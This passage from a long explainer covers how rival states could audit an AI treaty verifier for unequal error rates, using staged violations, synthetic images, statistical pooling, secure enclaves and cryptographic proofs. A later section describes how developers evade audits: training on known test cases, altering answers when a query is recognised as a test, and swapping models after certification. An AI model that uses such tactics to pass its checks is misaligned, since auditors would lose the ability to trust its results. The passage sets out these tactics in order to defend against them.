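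The parties can stage as many violations as they can afford, which may not be many. *Safeguards-Informed Hybrid Imagery Dataset*, by Rutkowski, Gastelum and colleagues, describes real-world staging of safeguards images as costly and limited in scope. It does happen on a small scale, as when staff of the Applied Nuclear Physics Program (2024) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory went to the Nevada National Security Site to collect data for software that recognizes containers of nuclear material. The American yield formula was fitted to this same old test site, and results from there would again need checking somewhere else.

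Deciding who should stage the violations is harder. If American engineers stage them all, the test will measure how well the verifier catches the kinds of cheating Americans think of. If state B stages violations on its own territory, it has good reason to make them easy to find, because a low measured miss rate will reassure its rival and hide the verifier's weak points. A partial solution is for the rival to design the violations and the host to build a random selection of them.

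Test cases can be easier to produce in seismic monitoring. *Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation* (Thorossian, 2026) recommends injection tests, in which the tester adds an artificial signal of known size to real background noise. Auditors could add the same simulated explosion to recordings from stations in both states. But they would have to assume how the rock in each state alters the signal, and the Nevada formula was wrong because of an assumption like this.

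### Matched pairs

Auditors could also pair each site in A with a similar one in B, for instance two gas-fired power plants of the same size and age. Only the pairs in which the verifier flags one site and not the other would then provide evidence of a gap. Matching reduces the number of sites needed only if sites that the verifier gets wrong in one state tend to have partners that it gets wrong in the other. With rates of 5% and 10% again, and both sites flagged in 4% of pairs, the test needs 218 pairs instead of 435 sites per state.

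Matching can also hide the gap it is supposed to measure. If B puts tall fences around its plants and the auditor pairs them with the few fenced plants in A, the verifier will err equally often on both plants in a pair, and the comparison won't show B's extra false alarms. The parties should therefore match plants on what they do and how large they are, not on their fences, roofs or layout.

### Synthetic images

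Computers can produce any number of pictures of any facility, compliant or not. In *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery*, Hoster, Al-Sayed and colleagues (2024) built an imaginary nuclear power plant with software for making video games. They could rearrange its buildings, change the clouds and the camera angle, and set the number of cars in the parking lot. A second program then made the pictures look more like photographs. The team wanted the pictures for exercises in which people practice judging whether a state is keeping an agreement.

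The pictures were not fully realistic, with simplified streets and some inconsistent shadows. Hoster and colleagues also point out that the pictures reflect existing ideas of what a nuclear plant looks like. The designers modeled the buildings on plants they knew and used a photograph of a real plant as a guide, and the image program was trained on a small set of existing pictures. If an American team made test images of Chinese plants this way, it would partly be testing the verifier on American ideas of what Chinese plants look like.

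Nguyen and colleagues instead trained text-to-image models on their photographs and used them to generate pictures of plants in winter or in the desert. They had too few real images to check the results properly, and some sets of synthetic images scored better than the real photographs on their quality measure. Human judges are not a reliable check either. In the same study, people shown ordinary aerial pictures mistook 25% of the real ones for fakes and 57% of the best method's fakes for real ones.

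The best evidence on whether results from synthetic images carry over to real ones comes from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards*, by Gastelum, Shead and Marshall, describes Limbo, a collection of one million synthetic images and a few hundred real ones. The images show two kinds of steel container for uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. The researchers trained image classifiers on the synthetic images only.

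| Tested on | Share of alarms that were right | Share of containers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images, 48-inch containers | Over 87% | Under 15% |
| Real images, 30-inch containers | About 28% | About 50% |
| Real images, 30-inch containers, after training with look-alike objects | About 58% | About 65% |

The rows involve different containers, and another of the team's models performed worse on the 30-inch kind, so the switch to real images does not explain all of the drop. But the drop is large enough that a miss rate measured on synthetic images is not a reliable estimate of the rate on real ones. In *But it Looks so Real!*, the same team reports that people easily recognized the synthetic containers, and that early models often mistook humans for containers. The choice of background also changed the models' accuracy, although the backgrounds were unrelated to whether the object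 was present.

Synthetic images are more useful for finding the cause of a gap. An auditor could render the same plant twice, once with a low fence and once with a tall one, and see whether the score changes. If it rises by 0.5, the auditor has found a likely cause of a score shift without needing 435 sites. The auditor should then run a similar check on real images, since the model may respond differently to a rendered fence than to a real one.

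### Borrowing from similar facilities

Splitting the test cases by state and facility type leaves very few in each group. Medical researchers have this problem even with large datasets. The 5,000 hospital admissions in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) included 620 of women over 80, but only 6 of Hispanic women over 80. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found enough data for an adequate test in 75% of groups defined by one trait, 31% of those defined by two, and none of those defined by three. Splitting a verifier's test cases by state, facility type and season would also define each group by three traits.

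A hierarchical model reduces the problem by letting small groups borrow from related ones. It estimates each group's rate as a weighted average of the group's own result and the result for similar groups. The weight on the group's own result is

w = t² / (t² + s²)

where t is how much true rates typically vary between states and s is the random error in the group's own result. Suppose the verifier flags 2 of a state's 7 compliant nuclear plants, or 29%, while the rate for nuclear plants elsewhere is 5%. If t is 5 points, w is about 0.27 and the model's estimate is 11%. With 29 alarms at 100 plants, w would be 0.84 and the estimate 25%.

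Herlihy and colleagues' method, a regression that also pools related groups, was considerably more accurate than calculating each group's rate separately, especially for small groups. But pooling works least well for a state that really is different. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), on school test results, warns that borrowing information equally from all groups can introduce substantial bias for those that diverge from the general pattern. It proposes borrowing less where the data disagree. In the example above, if the true rate is 29%, the state with seven plants has a legitimate complaint, but the model's estimate leaves out most of the difference.

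A treaty between two states poses a further difficulty, because two states are too few to show how much states typically vary. The model could instead pool the gap between A and B across facility types, assuming that a verifier that is unfair to B's refineries is probably somewhat unfair to B's steel plants too.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary large-sample test when every relevant count is at least 30 and a Bayesian one otherwise, instead of pooling. It also calculates the smallest group in which a result could reveal a disadvantage. For example, if a system turns down 90% of everybody, the smallest such group has 35 members, all of whom must be turned down. The Bayesian method gives a usable answer for a small group, but not a precise one. With a flat prior, seven plants and no false alarms still leave a 5% chance that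 the true false-alarm rate is above 31%.

For groups too small to test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating the question as unresolved and examining other kinds of evidence, such as which features the model uses and how it reaches a decision. Its simulations confirmed the same planted gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. For a state with seven plants, learning that the training set contained none of them may be more informative than counting alarms.

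An inspectorate that tests many states can find gaps by chance. If it tested 190 states separately at the 5% level, it would expect to find unfairness to nine or ten of them even if the verifier treated all of them alike. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) presents a method that controls the expected share of flagged groups that are false findings. Such methods need checking with small groups, because two of the procedures simulated in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) produced far too many false findings at the group sizes tested.

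### Holding back a state

How the auditor divides the data between training and testing can matter as much as the amount of data. Setting aside test cases at random is the easiest method, but it gives misleading results, as Thorossian's review of machine learning in seismology explains. Every station has its own noise and local rock, so a model can learn a station's "fingerprint" instead of learning what an earthquake looks like. A random split puts the same stations in both training and testing, so the fingerprint helps the model on the test even though it is useless at a new station. Satellite images have the same weakness because, as *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* (2026) notes, a random test image often has a near-duplicate from the same place in the training set.

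Thorossian recommends holding back whole stations, whole regions and later periods instead. The review has no new measurements, but *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* (Adjei, 2026) shows how much the choice of split can change the result. Adjei trained nine models to predict maize harvests from satellite images, using 6,404 observations from five African countries. With random splits, the models explained 17% to 30% of the variation in harvests. When Adjei trained them on four countries and tested on the fifth, all nine did worse than guessing the average of the test data.

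Much of this was probably a shift in level. Average harvests in Rwanda were more than three times those in Nigeria, and a model trained elsewhere has no information about that difference. Adjei's accuracy measure penalizes both predictions that are too high everywhere and predictions that rank the fields wrongly, so it can't distinguish a shift in level from a reduced ability to tell fields apart.

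To tell a score shift from a loss of separation, auditors should report each state's curve of false alarms against misses across all thresholds. If two states' curves coincide but the same threshold falls at different points on them, the verifier has a score shift. If one state's curve is worse throughout, the verifier has a loss of separation for that state. Thorossian's simpler version is to fix the false-alarm rate and report the share of events detected at each station. Both methods are unreliable at low false-alarm rates when the test is small. With 100 compliant sites, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate depends on a single site's score.

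Leaving a whole state out of the training data and testing on it can also make a verifier look worse than it will be in use. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) finds that random splits are often too optimistic, but that tests which separate training and test sites geographically can be much too pessimistic when the training data already cover the area of interest. If the treaty gives developers images of declared sites in both states, the model in use will have been trained on both, unlike one tested with B left out. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) reports both kinds of test and treats the results as upper and lower bounds. This seems sensible for a verifier too, provided the random split puts all images of a given site in either the training set or the test set.

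The gap between the bounds can be small on average and large in particular places. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) tested a model that identifies the poorest areas of Sri Lanka. The model found 87% of them with a random split and 83% when neighboring areas were kept together. When whole provinces were held out, the share ranged from 46% to 94% across provinces.

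A separate test on cases from later periods would show whether the verifier's accuracy in one state is declining because that state has started to build differently or to park trucks outside its bunkers.

### Who decides what was a violation?

All these calculations assume that the auditor knows which cases are violations. Somebody has to label them, and *A Large Safeguards-informed Hybrid Imagery Dataset For Computer Vision Research And Development* (Gastelum, Shead and Rushdi, 2021) notes that even experts make mistakes and disagree about safeguards images. If A's analysts supply all the labels, the auditor will treat their mistakes about B as correct labels.

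Since violations are rare, a few wrong labels can badly distort the miss rate. Suppose B has 980 compliant sites and 20 violations, and the verifier has a 5% false-alarm rate and a 20% miss rate. Also suppose A's analysts wrongly label 20 of the compliant sites as violations.

| | Measured false-alarm rate | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 5.0% | 20% |
| Wrong labels, and the verifier makes the same 20 mistakes | 3.0% | 10% |
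| Wrong labels, and the verifier judges those 20 sites correctly | 5.1% | 60% |

The second row is more likely if the same analysts labeled the training data. The verifier has learned their misreadings, so the audit counts 20 false accusations against B as successes. In the third row, the verifier is right where the analysts are wrong, so the audit makes it look nearly useless. A larger sample would not correct either result.

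Thorossian recommends treating labels as imperfect observations and reporting how often analysts agree. For a treaty, analysts from both states could label every case separately, without seeing the verifier's score. The auditor would then calculate the error rates separately with each state's labels. If the verifier passes the equivalence test with both sets, the disputed labels don't change the result. If it passes with only one set, the two governments disagree about the sites and will have to settle that by inspection before they can judge the model.

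## How could each party check the verifier without exposing its facilities?

Two rival states could each bring test cases to a sealed computer that they guard together, run the verifier there, and take away only the error rates. Researchers have tested most of the necessary methods on small models or inside companies, but there is no published case of rival states auditing a treaty verifier this way.

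Measuring the verifier's error rates in state B requires a test set of several hundred of B's sites, each labeled with its true status and some evidence for that label. This test set is sensitive because B's rival would find it very useful in a war. The rival may also doubt the labels, since B can gain from a skewed test. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each side let foreign specialists measure one explosion at its test site, but few governments would open several hundred sites to them.

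The information that needs hiding depends on the verifier. State A can already photograph State B's factories from orbit, so for satellite images it is mostly the labels and the evidence behind them. For video from inside a plant, or for export records, the data are secret too. If A built the verifier, it will also want to hide the model from B, which could otherwise use its own copy to practice evading it.

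### One audit, step by step

The procedure below combines steps from research on auditing commercial models and on verifying AI agreements. Suppose A and B share a verifier that searches satellite images for prohibited plants.

1. The developers freeze the model, including its threshold and the software that prepares the images, and publish a cryptographic commitment to it. This is a short string calculated from the model's files. It reveals nothing about them, but an altered file would no longer match it.
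2. The states agree on the facility types, the margins, the number of cases and the formula for the verdict.
3. Each state labels a pool of its own cases, larger than the test needs, and publishes a commitment to the pool.
4. A random draw picks the test cases. Each state commits to a secret number, both reveal their numbers, and the sum decides the draw. Neither state can steer it as long as the other chose its number at random.
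5. Both sides bring the model and the chosen cases to a jointly guarded room and run them on a computer with no outside connection.
6. Only a table of error rates, by state and facility type, leaves the room.
7. Each state challenges a random sample of the other's labels, and the other has to show its evidence for them.
8. The states repeat the audit whenever the developers change the model.

The order protects both sides. If the developers saw the test cases before freezing the model, they could train it to get exactly those cases right. If a state could try out the model before choosing its cases, it could pick the ones that gave the result it wanted.

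*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls a place like the guarded room a "neutral mutually verified data center". Both sides build, maintain and secure it, and neither can see the other's data inside.

The challenges in step 7 conflict most with secrecy. If 5% of B's 435 labels are wrong, A has to challenge about 55 of them to have a 95% chance of picking at least one that is wrong. With 20 challenges, the chance is about 65%. Each challenge exposes something about a real site, so B will want fewer challenges than A does. Staged violations are easier to check because they are mock-ups that contain little secret information, and both sides could inspect every one.

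Repeating the audit takes a lot of resources if it needs new cases each time. Cases that never left the room can be reused, but the developers may have seen any that a challenge exposed. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) explores a shortcut that uses one audit to work out which changed versions of a model would keep the same fairness score. Its experiments measure statistical parity (whether the model flags an equal share of each group), so the method would need to be adapted to error rates.

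### Three ways to keep the cases secret

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used one in *Attestable Audits* to build an audit for a developer and an auditor who distrust each other. The enclave first produces a signed record of the software it is running. Both parties check the record, encrypt their material so that only this enclave can open it, and send it in. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result, with a signed statement that ties the result to digital fingerprints of the model, the test data and the test code. Later users of the model can check that its fingerprint matches.

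Their prototype tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small language model. The test cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that such models process), compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without an enclave and 12 cents on a graphics chip. This expense would hardly matter for several hundred test cases. Trust is a bigger problem, because the signature depends on the hardware's maker. In the prototype that was Amazon, and China is unlikely to accept an American company's signature as evidence about an American verifier. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the maker it trusts, but then a flaw in any maker's hardware could leak the secrets.

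Multi-party computation avoids the need for one trusted chip by splitting the data. To hide a label of 1, meaning a violation, B might split it into 58 and −57 and send one number to each of two computers. Neither number means anything alone. Each computer adds up its numbers for all the sites, and the two totals together give the true count of violations. (Real systems choose the numbers so that they look completely random.)

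In *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a company using hiring software and a trusted third party each hold one share of an applicant's group, such as sex or ethnicity, and neither learns which group it is. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes an encrypted two-party system already in use at industrial scale, and reports that testing it cost at least ten times as much as testing comparable software run by one party. Both systems protect the counting, which takes much less computation than running a whole image model on split data.

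A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. But the party making the proof has to know that data. If A owns the model and proves its error rates, B learns nothing else about the model, but A has to see B's test cases to run the model on them. The method would protect B's sites better if both states had the model. B could then run it at home on its own secret cases and prove the error rates to A, though B could also use its copy to rehearse violations.

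| Method | What it can establish | What the states still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | This model and this code gave this result on this data | The hardware's maker and its physical security |
| Multi-party computation | The total, without anyone seeing the entries | That the parties holding the shares don't combine them |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model has this property on the stated data | Whoever chose the data |

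### What fairness proofs cover, and what they cost

*FairProof* (2024) uses zero-knowledge proofs to certify individual fairness, meaning that a model treats similar cases alike. On a set of German credit records, it took about 1.17 minutes per case. For a verifier, each certificate would cover one site and others very like it, but wouldn't show that two states' error rates are equal.

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) covers equality between groups, including equalized odds, which requires false positive and false negative rates to match across groups. The system records the model's answers while people use it, and the owner later proves that a random sample of those answers came from the model the owner committed to. The paper reports 9.7 seconds per query for a network with 42.5 million parameters.

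*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates a limit on unfairness without test cases, using the model's parameters and a few summary statistics, such as how far the two groups' averages differ on each feature. This took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters. The paper estimates that the method of Franzese and colleagues would need 343,000 seconds, almost four days, to prove the fairness of a network with only 62,000 parameters. But FairZK mainly proves statistical parity, which is a poor goal for a treaty. Average pixel values also describe factories much less well than average income or age describes people.

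A more direct approach is to prove each of the verifier's answers and then count the errors. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports a system that takes 2.2 seconds per image for VGG-16, an older image classifier. An audit with 435 compliant sites in each of two states would require 870 answers, which would take about 32 minutes. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the same system takes 150 seconds per token. Even if each answer were a single token, the audit would take about 36 hours, not counting the time to read the images.

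*Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that such proofs have too much overhead to use with the largest models without further research. *zkComposer* (2026) measured 147.7 seconds to prove a 64-token response that took less than a tenth of a second to produce. But this delay matters most to a company with millions of customers who expect quick responses. Two governments that audit a verifier once a year could wait a week for the result, provided the model fits in the machine's memory.

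Faster methods exist, but their guarantees are weaker. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that takes only milliseconds, whereas an earlier system took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The faster method relies on cryptographic assumptions and also on an observed difference between the internal workings of different models. A state with a large budget and a strong motive would be the hardest test of whether that difference is reliable.

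### A computer that both sides trust

None of this helps if the computer in the room secretly copies what goes into it. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip after manufacture without destroying it. Simpler chips are easier to verify because rival states could make them together on older production lines. Harack and colleagues propose such chips for devices that monitor data centers, but they may suit a verifier audit even better, since processing several hundred images doesn't require a fast computer.

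Much of what two other reports propose for verifying AI agreements also remains to be built. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says states would still have to create infrastructure that includes small computing clusters both sides can physically secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests enclaves that run only code both sides have approved, but warns that existing AI chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced state. It adds that physical access can often make up for missing technology. In an audit, guards from both states and a room without cables to the outside could provide some of the security that the chips lack.

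These reports are about AI training and deployment on thousands of chips, so applying them to a verifier is an inference. Auditing the verifier is a far smaller job, and the states could rehearse it on ordinary sites, such as bakeries and car parks, before involving anything secret.

Harack and colleagues advise states to keep parts of their tests secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. But A would then have to let B's unseen material run beside its model, and might fear that the material was meant to extract the model. They propose a partial solution called "meta-evaluation", which checks that a secret test does what its owner declares and nothing else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility of having an AI system that both sides trust run the tests, though that system would need its own audit.

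### What a proof leaves open

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models passed an audit requiring 99% accuracy but were less than 30% accurate on fresh data from the same source. The developer knew the test cases in advance and trained the models on those cases with the right labels and on near-copies of them with wrong labels. The training followed the declared procedure, so a cryptographic proof of it would have been valid.

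Six of the nine published certification schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable, often because the developer might see the test data before committing to a model. Their remedy is to draw fresh cases only after the developer has committed, as in the procedure above. They need 10,000 cases to guarantee that a model's true error rate is no more than 4 percentage points above the target, with at most one chance in a thousand of a wrong verdict. With 435 cases and one chance in 20 of a wrong verdict, the same formula allows an excess of 13 points. The formula is cautious, and methods designed for rare errors give tighter bounds from the same cases, but a small sample still limits what any proof can guarantee.

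A proof also cannot show that the cases are representative. Suppose state B's sites score the same as A's, with 5% false alarms and 19.6% misses at the threshold of 1.645. For its pool, B chooses innocent sites that look suspicious and violations that are easy to spot, so that both groups score 0.5 higher than B's sites normally do. The audit would then measure 12.6% false alarms and 8.8% misses, the same rates that a real score shift against B would produce. If the states responded by raising B's threshold to 2.145, the verifier's real miss rate in B would rise from 19.6% to 36%, even though every proof was valid.

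Statistical checks may not detect that a sample was chosen to make an unfair system look fair. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, studied how a company could choose such a sample while keeping it similar to the full data. An authority needs access to the full data to test for this. For satellite images, the states could come close to full access by drawing the sample from all industrial buildings above a certain size that both can see from orbit. B would label only the buildings drawn. This doesn't work for hidden plants, so A should design the violations that B stages.

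A developer can also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) recount a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found.

If the developer keeps the model in-house and answers the auditor's questions from there, it can hide a gap in error rates by changing a few answers. The minimum number of changes is the part of the gap that exceeds the allowed margin, multiplied by the size of the smaller group and rounded up. If the false-alarm rates in states A and B differ by 8 percentage points, the margin is 5 points, and the auditor tests 435 compliant sites in each state, changing 14 of the 870 answers could hide the problem. In a state with seven plants, two of them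 wrongly flagged, it would take two changed answers.

Godinot and colleagues propose that the developer answer a larger agreed set of cases, perhaps 2,000, from which the auditor secretly looks up 400. Private information retrieval keeps the developer from seeing which answers the auditor looks up, and the auditor from seeing the rest. To cheat, the developer would therefore have to falsify answers across the whole set. The auditor also includes some cases for which it already knows the model's real answer. In their calculations, the chance of catching the developer often roughly doubled, but it stayed very small when one group supplied only 8% of the cases. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) takes a related approach, in which the auditor compares the answers with expectations that the developer doesn't know.

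Running a frozen model in a shared room prevents all of this during the audit, but not afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a developer could gain by switching to a model that gives the same answers on the audited cases and different ones elsewhere. Suppose states A and B have 1,000 sites each, the audited model flags 5% of the sites in each state, and the auditor checks 870 of the 2,000 sites. Whichever sites the auditor chose, the replacement model could flag B's sites at a rate at least 13 percentage points higher than A's.

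The commitment exposes such a switch only if somebody checks that each later alarm came from the committed model. This check is easy to arrange for a shared verifier, but if A watches B with A's own satellites, B can't control which model A runs at home. The treaty could still provide that an alarm entitles A to an inspection only if it comes with a proof that the audited model produced it.

### Who should see which error rate?

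The miss rates are the dangerous part of the table, because a government could use them to choose where to cheat. The false-alarm rates would help it much less, because they only measure how often the verifier flags sites where no one is cheating.

The two states don't need the same numbers. False alarms at B's sites harm B, and misses there harm A. The computer could therefore give B the false-alarm rates for B's sites and give A the miss rates, then do the reverse for A's sites. Both states would learn whether each gap was within the margin. Both could also read the code that produced the table, even though each would see only half of the table.

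Some information would still leak. If B knows that the verifier misses 20% of violations at A's ports, and is told that the gap between the two states' ports is within 10 points, it can estimate that the verifier misses between 10% and 30% at its own. This leak is tolerable if the rates are low. If they are high everywhere, knowing that they are similar gives little reassurance, and B has learned that its own violations would often be missed.

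An error rate reveals more about each case when it is based on fewer cases. If the test includes only one staged violation of a certain type, the miss rate is either 0% or 100%, and a state that saw it would learn whether the disguise worked. The states could agree not to release rates based on fewer than 30 cases. B could still learn how well a disguise works by using it in all 30, which is another reason to let A design the staged violations.

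Repeated audits create a similar risk. Suppose one audit finds 22 false alarms among 435 of B's sites, and the next, after B adds a single site, finds 23 among 436. If nothing else has changed, B knows that the verifier flags the new site, which B may have built to resemble a secret one. Replacing many sites at once would make this harder to infer. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, recommends testing in advance what a monitoring system reveals under repeated queries and in combination with other data.

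Outsiders need some detail too, or a government could dismiss any unwelcome result as invented. For sensitive tests, Daley proposes a panel that both sides trust, which would publish its conclusions and the range of uncertainty but protect its methods. Other states could then see whether "no significant gap" came from 40 sites or 400, which a simple pass or fail would hide, without learning which disguises worked.

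### One verifier or two?

If both states use a single shared verifier, they have only one set of error rates to dispute. But they have to build it together, and if each keeps a copy, each can practice evading it. They could instead keep the only copy in the guarded room, though they would then have to negotiate every update.

Alternatively, each state could build its own verifier and run it on both states' sites. The states would accept any result on which the two verifiers agreed and have inspectors examine the sites where they disagreed. The table shows how this would work for a state with 980 compliant sites and 20 violations, if each verifier wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites and misses 20% of violations. In the last column, the two verifiers' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

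| | One verifier | Two, unrelated errors | Two, related errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms that every verifier raises | 49 | About 2 | About 26 |
| Disagreements for inspectors | None | About 100 | About 50 |
| Violations that no verifier flags | 4 | About 1 | About 2 |

The last column is probably more realistic. If two teams train their models on the same public photographs, the models will make many of the same mistakes, and their agreement could make a false accusation seem more credible.

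If each state runs its own verifier, neither has to hand over its model, and a state that cheats has to deceive a model it has never seen. But either state can abuse the arrangement. If B's verifier never flags anything in B, every alarm from A's verifier becomes a disagreement, which mostly wastes the inspectors' time. A's verifier could also flag everything in B, giving A a reason to inspect anything it likes. The treaty would therefore have to cap each verifier's false-alarm rate, and the states would still need a joint audit in the guarded room to check it.

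Past practice favors two verifiers when there are only two parties. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), the Uppsala brief on treaty data, finds that bilateral treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties use inspectors from an institution almost half the time, and a shared verifier would suit them better, because the results of 50 national models would rarely all agree. For monitoring data centers, Harack and colleagues also suggest running two independent systems in parallel, so that a state needs to trust the technology behind only one of them.

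The main limit may be the number of inspections that states will accept. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. A verifier that produced even 50 disagreements a year would need a way to settle most of them without an inspection, such as a closer satellite image.

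## What can be done once a gap is found?

If an audit finds a score shift, the parties can correct it by changing a single number. A loss of separation is harder to fix because the verifier needs better evidence about the state where it performs poorly, such as more local training examples, another sensor or extra inspections. Training methods meant to protect the worst-off group have a mixed record, while adding local examples has usually helped. Some error will remain, so the treaty must also specify what a state may do in response to an alarm.

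### Correcting a score shift

If all of state B's scores are 0.5 too high, raising its threshold by 0.5, from 1.645 to 2.145, gives B the same error rates as A, 5.0% false alarms and 19.6% misses. Recalibration has the same effect but subtracts 0.5 from each of B's scores instead, much as seismologists subtracted the bias from Soviet magnitudes.

Auditors can find a shift with fewer sites if they compare average scores instead of counting alarms, because an alarm count ignores how far each site's score is from the threshold. Telling a 5% false-alarm rate from a 12.6% one takes 217 compliant sites per state. If scores are normally distributed, that difference corresponds to a shift of 0.5 standard deviations, which auditors can detect from average scores with about 63 compliant sites per state at the same power.

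Data from compliant sites can't show whether the scores of violations have shifted too. Suppose B fences its innocent plants but leaves its secret ones unfenced to avoid attention. The scores of its violations then still center on 2.5, and raising the threshold to 2.145 increases the miss rate from 19.6% to 36%. The parties should therefore test the verifier on some staged violations before they change anything.

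One treaty body already uses local thresholds. Underground nuclear explosions can leak radioactive xenon, but ordinary nuclear facilities release it too. The organization that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty classes a reading as abnormal if it exceeds

median + 3 × (Q3 − Q1)

where the median and the quartiles Q1 and Q3 come from up to a year of readings at the same station. A reading that is abnormal in clean air can therefore be normal downwind of a busy nuclear plant. This is only a first screening, and the thresholds belong to stations, not states. An AI verifier that updated its thresholds this way would also be open to manipulation, since a state could slowly make its innocent sites look more suspicious until the threshold rose.

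### When no threshold works

If B's violations are harder to see instead, lowering the threshold reduces misses only by adding false alarms. Lowering it from 1.645 to 1.145, for example, cuts the miss rate from 55.8% to 36.1% but raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 12.6%.

A second sensor can help if its errors are unrelated to the first one's. Let d1 and d2 be the distances between the average scores of violations and compliant sites on each sensor, in standard deviations. The best combination of the two has a distance of

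d = √(d1² + d2²)

B has a distance of 1.5 and A has 2.5, so B would need a second, better sensor, with a distance of 2.0, to match A. A second sensor only as good as the first would raise B's combined distance to 2.12 and give a miss rate of about 32% at a 5% false alarm rate. If the two sensors' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the miss rate would be about 46%. A thermal camera or an air sampler would therefore probably help more than another satellite taking the same kind of picture.

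### Training for the worst state

Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all examples, so a state with few examples has little influence on the result. Reweighting makes each of those examples count for more. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) repeatedly shifts weight during training toward whichever group currently has the highest error.

Neither method can add information that the examples lack. In the original *WILDS* results, group DRO scored 30.8% in the worst region, compared with 32.3% for ordinary training. The test was not quite fair, because group DRO was protecting groups defined by year, not region. But *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) also reports that existing methods of this kind did no better than ordinary training on the same task.

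Reweighting did better on another task in *WILDS*, detecting toxic online comments. Giving toxic and harmless comments equal weight raised accuracy in the worst group from 56.0% to 69.2% but lowered average accuracy from 92.2% to 89.8%. Also balancing the data by whether a comment mentioned Black people slightly improved accuracy on those comments but reduced it for some other groups, including harmless comments that mentioned LGBTQ people.

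More recent results are better for satellite images. *Who Needs Labels?* (Gardès, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of adapting a large general-purpose image model to the regional task and to recognizing animals in wildlife photographs.

| Method | Satellite images, worst-group accuracy | Wildlife photographs, F1 in new places |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training of the whole model | 40.5% | 43.4 |
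| Group DRO | 46.4% | 26.1 |
| Original model, training only a small classifier on top | 45.0% | 51.4 |
| Adaptation on unlabeled images | 48.4% | 50.0 |
| The same, guided by metadata | 53.3% | 52.9 |

Group DRO did better than ordinary training on satellite images but much worse on wildlife images. Even on satellite images, it was only 1.4 points better than training a small classifier on top of the unchanged original model.

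The best method used metadata, the records of where and when each image was taken. For satellite images, it rewarded the model for learning features that reveal the subregion and penalized features that reveal the year. The gain disappeared when the researchers rewarded the model for learning all 13 available kinds of metadata.

The method with the best worst-group accuracy poses a problem for a treaty because it deliberately teaches the model to identify where its data comes from. A state may reasonably fear that its identity will affect the model's findings. Gardès and colleagues warn that metadata such as geographic origin can reproduce or amplify bias. The parties would have to check the error rates instead of trusting that the model can't tell the states apart.

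### Adding local examples

Adding images from later years to the training set for the *WILDS* regional task raised worst-region accuracy by 16 points and lowered average accuracy on the earlier years by only 0.7 points. But this took about 38,000 new images, half the training set, which is far more than a treaty could provide. In a medical task from the same collection, adding just one tissue slide from a new hospital to the training data raised accuracy on that hospital's other nine slides from 71.0% to 82.9%, although results varied a lot between runs.

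In *PLANTEUR*, Wolters, Tseng and colleagues (2026) measured the value of local data in more detail by mapping crops in French tropical territories such as Réunion and Guadeloupe. They scored models out of 100 by how well the predicted area of each class overlapped with the true area. Their best model scored 40.8 with full local training data and averaged 25.3 on islands left out of training. In another test, they trained it on a few labeled pixels per class from the territories and the same number from mainland France.

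| Local pixels per class | Score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.4 |
| 100 | 30.7 |
| 1,000 | 31.0 |
| Full local training set | 40.8 |

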